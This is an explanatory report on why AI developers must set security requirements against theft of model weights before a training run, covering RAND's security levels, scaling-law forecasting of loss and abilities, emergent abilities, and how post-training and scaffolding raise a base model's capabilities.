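# Setting Security Requirements for an AI Model Before Its Training Run

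## What must be decided before a training run, and what is still unknown?

Developers of large AI models have to protect them from theft. Some of the strongest protections take years to build, while a training run takes weeks or months. A developer that waits to see what its new model can do before ordering protection may hold a dangerous model for a long time without adequate security. The alternative is to choose the level of protection before training begins, without yet knowing what the model will be able to do. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are at least as capable as the best models that exist when they are made.

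### What a thief takes

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the network's mistakes. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, is the usual reference on the theft of weights. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND concentrates on the weights partly because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100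 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost, but running a stolen copy still takes chips and knowledge of the architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights may reveal. RAND's 2024 estimate of the running cost was under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

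*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training recipe has value only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model file, because the thief can make more copies, and may not notice it, because the original stays where it was. When a model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can filter customers' requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also gives little protection, since a thief can remove that training, as Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on AI security, noted in the talk *Security*. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their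 time, citing press accounts of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Developers who publish their model's weights only have to consider how to protect them until publication, because guarding any particular copy has no value after that.

### From the plan to the release

Before a training run starts, there are no weights, but the developer knows the run's inputs in some detail. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company already has at this point: expected start and end dates, a description of the data, the computing cluster's location and security measures, and the approximate training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. The list also includes the model's expected capability, which would be the most useful item to a security team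 but is only a prediction.

Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most compute. The model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Throughout the run, the developer can track the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss does not directly measure whether the model can do a particular task, such as break into a bank's computer systems. At intervals the training software also saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. Each checkpoint is itself a model, though usually weaker than the finished one, so from early in the run the cluster and its attached storage hold weights that a thief could copy. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

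Post-training covers everything after that: fine-tuning on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They learn a great deal about the model in these weeks, though it keeps changing as they test it. Copies of the weights also spread, because researchers need them to make variants and to study the model's inner workings. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move them back into data centers.

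A developer's staff often start using a model before its development has ended. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use such models to write code, run research, generate training data and test other models. Developers learn things from this work that tests miss. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with its model Mythos Preview. Internal use also means the weights run on servers that employees, and increasingly software agents, query all day.

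Release moves the weights onto servers that customers can reach over the internet, or sometimes onto a customer's own premises, which RAND treats as a separate environment to protect. The developer still does not fully understand the model at this point. It may keep fine-tuning the model, and users build software around it, called scaffolding, that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

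### Theft before release

Copies of the weights appear early, then, and knowledge of what they can do arrives late. That makes the release date a poor deadline for security, though it is the date around which many companies have organized their safety testing. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, compares the habit to crash tests for cars, where the main danger begins with the customer. A powerful model can endanger the public while it sits in storage. METR also argues that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can withdraw a model from customers or forbid its staff to run it, and the risks from those uses stop. If it stops training, the weights it has already made can still be stolen. (Deleting every copy would end the exposure, at the price of the whole investment, and would do nothing about a theft that had already happened.)

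Mythos Preview is one example of the interval. Its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026. The card is dated April 7. That day, Anthropic held the model back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). For those six weeks, and for some unknown part of the training before them, an intruder could have targeted a model that had some or all of those skills and was unavailable to the public.

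A model may also never be released. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A security rule tied to release would not have applied to that model. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to deploy them publicly. The sample is small, but the reasons participants gave are plausible. A company gains by speeding up its own research, and competitors can train on a public model's outputs. Existing law does not fully cover unreleased models either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*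 (2026) finds the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" so blurred that systems in daily internal use can escape obligations.

Releasing a model puts its weights on more servers, lets attackers try to reconstruct it from its answers, and ends the secrecy that, as METR concedes, gives an unannounced model some protection. A developer may well want stronger security at release than before it, but these added risks don't justify leaving the weights poorly protected until then.

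### RAND's five security levels

The common scale for how much protection a model needs is still RAND's from 2024. It defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop, and describes those attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) extend the scale, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed draft requirements for its top level.

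| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means and more access |
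| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from the first row to the last, and RAND makes weaker claims about the defences as it grows. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. No public figures exist on developers' progress, but Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers had about finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind.

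For each level, RAND also lists the measures it thinks a system would need at a minimum. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. So a developer aiming for SL4 has no agreed list of measures to follow. Even an expensive defence can fail because of one gap, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

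RAND did not say which models warrant which security level. Developers decide this using capability thresholds, which are specified abilities that require stronger protection once a model has them. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

### The decision

Suppose the weights of a planned model become dangerous in a thief's hands on date *T*, that they then call for security level *s*, and that the developer needs a lead time *L*(*s*) to get that level working. It must start building no later than

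*T* − *L*(*s*).

Suppose pretraining begins in January, a checkpoint saved in March has the dangerous ability, and the right level of security takes eighteen months to build. The developer should have started building it sixteen months before the run. If it took only two months, the developer could have started on the day the run did. A long lead time means the developer has to choose a level of security before it knows what the model will be able to do.

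The developer knows none of these quantities well. *T* and *s* depend on what the run will produce and on what later training will add. Belfield thinks companies can and should make predictions, but accepts that a given amount of compute and data can still yield surprises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A thief with enough skill can also do post-training, so a base model that looks harmless when stolen may become harmful later.

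As for *L*, RAND warned in 2024 that some of the higher measures might take years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues devote their first draft to these measures, such as secure buildings and specialized hardware, because companies cannot add them at short notice. Their task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Even with the slow preparation done, that final step could take longer than a pretraining run.

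The developer chooses under uncertainty and can err in either direction. It may spend money and slow its research for protection the model turns out not to need, or it may secure the model too lightly and lose the weights, which no later spending can recover. But it doesn't have to decide everything at once. RAND advises organizations that must climb several security levels quickly to start the slow measures from the higher levels early, alongside the quick ones from the lower levels. In that case, the uncertain decisions before the run are mostly about the slow measures.

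Developers have four methods for setting protection ahead of time, and can combine them. With a forecast, the developer predicts what the run will produce from the planned compute, data and model size, and sets protection to suit that model. A trigger is a threshold fixed in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a level of measured ability, above which a stronger requirement applies. With checkpoint tests, the developer tests the model during the run and raises protection, or pauses, if the results are higher than expected. A buffer makes the requirement apply before the point where the developer expects danger, to allow for errors in the other three methods.

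## How well can scaling laws forecast what a run will produce?

A forecast has to use the planned compute and data to predict what somebody could do with the finished weights. Forecasters usually predict the pretraining loss from the size of the run, and then predict abilities from the loss. The first prediction has a decent record. The second is much less reliable, but security requirements depend on it because a thief would want the weights for the model's abilities rather than its low loss.

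### From compute to loss

Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains how to compute a model's loss. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over every token in the test text. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, one in a hundred adds 4.6, and a certain and correct prediction adds nothing. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 1.94 means a perplexity of about 7, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

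A scaling law predicts this number from the size of the run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the usual word for weights when one counts them) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

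*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, both added losses shrink slowly, and doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the second term.

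Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so for a fixed amount of compute a larger model means less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they tested this by training one large model, Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

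With *E* at its more exact value of 1.6934, the formula gives Chinchilla a parameter penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a loss of 1.94. If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and data each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.87. The tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers perplexity from 7.0 to 6.5.

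### Errors in the fit

The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. It also found more exact values of the original constants in comments in the source file of DeepMind's paper, with exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849. The refit has *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The three sets of constants give the following losses, using unrounded values for the refit.

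| Version of the formula | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, exponents rounded to two decimals | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Original, more exact exponents | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.86 |

Rounding the two exponents changes the predicted loss by 0.02. The refit predicts a loss for Chinchilla 0.05 higher than the original fit does with its more exact exponents. That difference is most of the reduction in loss that a tenfold increase in compute would bring. At a thousand times the compute (about 6 × 10^26 FLOP), the gap is 0.09. No developer would plan a run today with constants from 2022, since each new architecture and data mix needs its own fit, but a fit to in-house runs can go wrong in the same ways.

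Besiroglu and colleagues also objected that DeepMind's intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the company had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) supports the correction. Its software read the data points off the original figure and refitted the formula to many random resamples of them. The interval for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001. Starting every refit from the same solution, a common shortcut, reproduces the narrow interval. The central estimate stayed at 0.50, so DeepMind's main finding stands, but a safety margin based on the published interval would have been more than forty times too narrow.

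A developer can also choose its small runs badly, for example by always training on 20 tokens per parameter. *D* is then always 20 times *N*, so both penalties depend only on *N*. If the exponents α and β are close together, the penalties are hard to separate in the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the variance of the estimated constant *A* that, to leading order, quadruples when the gap between the exponents halves. Such a fit can still predict well for a larger run with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. It becomes risky when the larger run uses a different ratio, such as when the developer wants a small model that is cheap to serve and trains it on far more data.

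Forecasts can also get worse as they extend further beyond the runs used to make them. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described one group of DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs and predicted larger ones across a fifty-fold gap in compute, the predictions were less accurate, and they got worse as the gap grew. They propose a replacement that models training as a noisy descent towards the best available model and takes the batch size (the amount of data per update) into account. It predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs it was fitted to. However, this work was all at a small scale, and their largest run used about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, around a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

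### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known public demonstration of forecasting a frontier model's results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of much smaller models and extended it to GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

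Before training ended, the company also registered predictions of the model's programming ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The company left out the hardest problems because the method needs small models that solve a problem at least occasionally; otherwise there is no curve to extend. This is a problem for security, where the abilities that matter most are often ones that no small model shows.

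Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended it would have got the direction wrong.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers had been arguing about such jumps since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they passed a certain size, after which their performance rose steeply. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, which implies that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

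Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* passes with probability *p*^20. The pass rate is 1% when *p* is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

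Their argument doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even under smoother metrics. If this result holds up, some thresholds are real, and a developer could in principle identify the loss at which they occur, but only after some model has crossed them.

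The dispute matters less to a security planner than it seems to. An intrusion into a company network takes many steps in a row, and completing only some of them gains the intruder little. The all-or-nothing score is therefore often the right one, and it rises steeply whether or not a smoother quantity underlies it. The smoother quantity still helps a forecaster, who can predict *p* and convert it to a success rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. With 20 steps, an error of one percentage point in either direction from *p* = 0.95 gives a success rate anywhere from 29% to 44%. With 100 steps, the upper figure is eight times the lower. Real attackers can also retry a failed step, which the simple formula ignores.

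### Predicting particular abilities

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast from compute, even though the model only has to give the right option more probability than the others. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of models on twelve such tests. They found that the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model might have written, follows compute closely. But the test compares that answer with only three or so specific wrong ones. A model that gives 30% to the right answer scores a point if no wrong option gets more than 30%, and nothing if one gets 35%. The link with compute weakens when the probability is compared among the options, and again when the result is marked right or wrong. Forecasting the score also requires forecasting how the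 probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, which is much harder.

Tests in which the model writes out its own answer avoid that problem but add another variable, the number of attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, where a pass means at least one success in *k* attempts. The fitted exponent on compute rose from 0.121 to 0.375 as *k* increased. Ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the reducible error at the lower value and more than half at the higher one. A forecast for a single attempt therefore can't be used for many attempts. Someone with stolen weights can make as many attempts as their chips allow, so a security forecast has to specify the number it assumes.

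In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined existing results for 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, or showed mostly noise. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could completely alter the pattern.

Forecasts for a single test are unreliable, but forecasts of average performance are better. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) predicted the average error over a group of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. However, a capability threshold usually concerns one ability or a narrow group of them, and the result on one task can still be a surprise even when the forecast of the average is good.

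Agent performance is harder still to forecast, since agents use tools and work through long tasks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 language models by hiding later results and trying to predict them. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. For agents, they used release date to predict a rating based on human preferences between models' answers, then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. They forecast that by the start of 2026 an agent with modest tuning would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and the best agents 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the upper forecast was about six points too high. That is respectable for a forecast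 made most of a year ahead, but this benchmark is much studied and has a long run of earlier scores, which most dangerous abilities do not have. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts also shows how much an agent's score depends on work done after pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers forecast a model's loss, a figure outsiders rarely see. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a common yardstick for safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined these losses in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026,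 seven times as fast. Extending the old trend over the nine months to November would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives about 0.12.

The size of the break depends on how the trend is drawn. Other methods give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report from the Swedish technology site Techkoll. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some doubts about the measurement itself. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so loss per token can rise without the model being any worse, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The held-out sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may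 be an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

If the break is real, one fairly ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, as the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then finished a model known as Spud around March 2026, and later runs could add compute that the failed attempts had left unused. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's record fits this explanation well, since by Mowshowitz's reading the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

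The catch-up account explains the flat years, and a clearing backlog would account for part of the steep fall after them. It may not explain everything. According to Techkoll, METR also saw a speed-up in 2026 in the curve Anthropic published in December, though it was weaker and followed years in which the loss had kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so nobody can compare their curves point by point. The cause matters for the next forecast, because the decline should slow once a backlog clears but may continue if the gains come from faster research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of improvements in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

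Even so, the break does not show that scaling laws failed. The chart's horizontal axis shows dates, while a scaling law needs compute, which is the version Raschka asked for. OpenAI's staff may have predicted all 13 losses from small runs, and the published chart would look the same. The record does count against forecasts that extend a trend over time, which are often all that outsiders have. Developers face the same problem when they plan security for a model two or three generations away whose training recipe does not exist yet.

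The second step, from loss to ability, has a worse record. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses but very different abilities, because post-training improved so much in between. After February 2026 loss fell, but Techkoll reports that two indexes combining many benchmark scores, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. As a possible explanation, METR staff hypothesize in a research note that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that progress there can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. A planner who had converted loss into ability at a fixed rate would have under-secured the models of 2025 and perhaps over-secured some of those of 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, defends loss as a way to forecast a model's strength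 after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

### A probability for each threshold

A security planner should ask for the probability that the model will cross a given threshold, rather than a single predicted level of ability. Suppose that a score of 60% on a test of hacking skill would call for stronger protection, and the forecast for the planned model is 50%. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 16% with a standard error of 10 points and about 31% with a standard error of 20 points. The less certain forecast justifies more preparation, even though the expected score is the same. When the forecast is above the threshold, greater uncertainty lowers the probability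 of crossing it.

Most of the standard error usually comes from the second step, predicting the score from the loss. Suppose the score rises by one point for each 0.01 that the loss falls, the loss forecast has a standard error of 0.05, and the link from loss to score has a standard error of 20 points. The loss forecast then contributes 5 points of error. If the two errors are independent, the total is the square root of 5² + 20², or about 20.6 points. A perfect loss forecast would reduce that only to 20. A developer with limited staff time would do better to run more tests of the dangerous ability on the models it already has than to improve the loss forecast.

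To estimate its forecast error, the developer can hold out its most recent models, forecast their results from older ones across a gap in compute similar to the one it now faces, and measure how far off the forecasts were. With only a handful of past models, this gives a rough estimate, but one based on actual forecast errors. The developer can't rely on the error intervals from the fitted curve, because such intervals have performed badly. It also has to estimate the error separately for each threshold, because a run may have a 60% chance of helping amateur hackers and a 5% chance of automating AI research, and the two may call for different security levels.

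No backtest covers a change that has never happened before. In late 2025, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It also reported a cautious upper bound for April 2026 of 13 hours and 25 minutes, the 97.5th percentile of its projection. The projection assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute would break the trend. OpenAI's pretraining loss broke its own trend within those months. The benchmark indexes did not break theirs, but the projection could not assign a probability to either kind of break, so a security planner has to add one by judgment.

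## How much can later training and tools add to a base model?

A forecast of pretraining loss describes the base model, which few people use directly. A base model continues the text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To repair software or plan an intrusion, it needs further training, tools or both. The developer does this work first, but anyone who has the weights can continue it.

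### Where the gains come from

Fine-tuning can take very little compute compared with pretraining. To make WebGPT in 2021, OpenAI collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this training used about a ten-thousandth of the compute of GPT-3's pretraining.

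Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers but no examples of good ones. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At large scale, this produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

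Scaffolding does not change a model's weights. LATS, a scaffolding program from 2023, lets a model try several courses of action, test its own code and backtrack when an approach fails. With LATS, the older GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on the HumanEval programming problems, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

That extra computation itself improves performance. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. However, someone still has to identify which attempt succeeded. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a second model to grade 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem, then submitted the one with the highest grade. A hacker often doesn't need a grader, because it is usually clear whether a break-in worked, but each failure may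 alert the target.

Getting the most out of a model through prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation. The two SWE-bench forecasts for early 2026 assumed different amounts of elicitation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator helps with arithmetic and a browser helps with facts, so their benefits are hard to compare directly. Davidson and colleagues convert the benefit of each enhancement into pretraining compute. They add the enhancement to a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and measure its score on a test. They then estimate the compute *C*′ that an efficiently trained model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as using five times the pretraining compute.

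Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Toolformer, a 2023 model made by fine-tuning GPT-J to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters, and its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The fine-tuning used 262 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the pretraining compute. Toolformer then outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20 times as much as GPT-J's, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tests above 20. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model with seven times its compute, so the gain was above 7. Its translation hardly improved, even with a translation tool, so the gain there was 1.

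The lower bound of 20 may be too high, because the definition assumes efficient training and GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size. It had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of data, far fewer than Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. Under their formula, an efficiently trained model would need only 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on how the exponents are rounded, to match the loss the formula predicts for GPT-3. Toolformer's gain over such a model would be between 7 and 9.

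Most enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. The one-time computation needed to add an enhancement was typically under 1% of that used in pretraining, and sometimes under 0.01%. The computation needed per answer varied more, from no increase to 100 or 200 times as much. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than their own experiments, and they have little confidence in any single figure.

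They observed that many enhancements work only once a model is big enough, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helped bigger models more. A developer that measures the gain on its current model may therefore underestimate it for the next one. The pattern isn't reliable, though, because a check on somewhat newer models found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting. Some gains also can't be expressed as a ratio because they start from zero. For example, some scaffolding let models run chemistry experiments through laboratory hardware, which the bare model could not do at all.

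### Equal loss, unequal ability

The 2023 survey came before reasoning models, and most of the gains it reported were on single tests. More recent comparisons use indexes that combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, the best models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

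Anthropic has its own version of the index, and Kaplan set its scores beside pretraining losses in December 2026 to show how much loss leaves out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures. The table adds Epoch AI's scores for the same models. ("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
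|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The three Sonnets came out within eight months. Their loss hardly changed, yet the last scores 10 to 12 points above the first, which is nearly two years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning training. The OpenAI models differ even more, with loss falling by 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3 while the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss in the group, but o3 scores 12 points higher on one index and 9 points higher on the other. Anthropic chose these examples to support its case against a limit based on loss alone, but Epoch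 AI's independent scores put the models in almost the same order.

According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and did at least as well as the trend from earlier models predicted. But other parts of training were giving better results for far less money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says they believe OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

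These scores allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from OpenAI's reasoning training. GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4 and scores 11.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 11.4 points, then o3's lead of 18.3 points over GPT-4o is equivalent to 10^(18.3/11.4), or about 40 times the compute. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's score is wide, and that uncertainty alone puts the estimate anywhere from 12 to about 260 times. The true figure is more likely above 40 than below it, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in data and fine-tuning, so the extra compute alone added fewer than 11.4 points. Unlike most of the gains from 2023, this one covers a broad set of tests.

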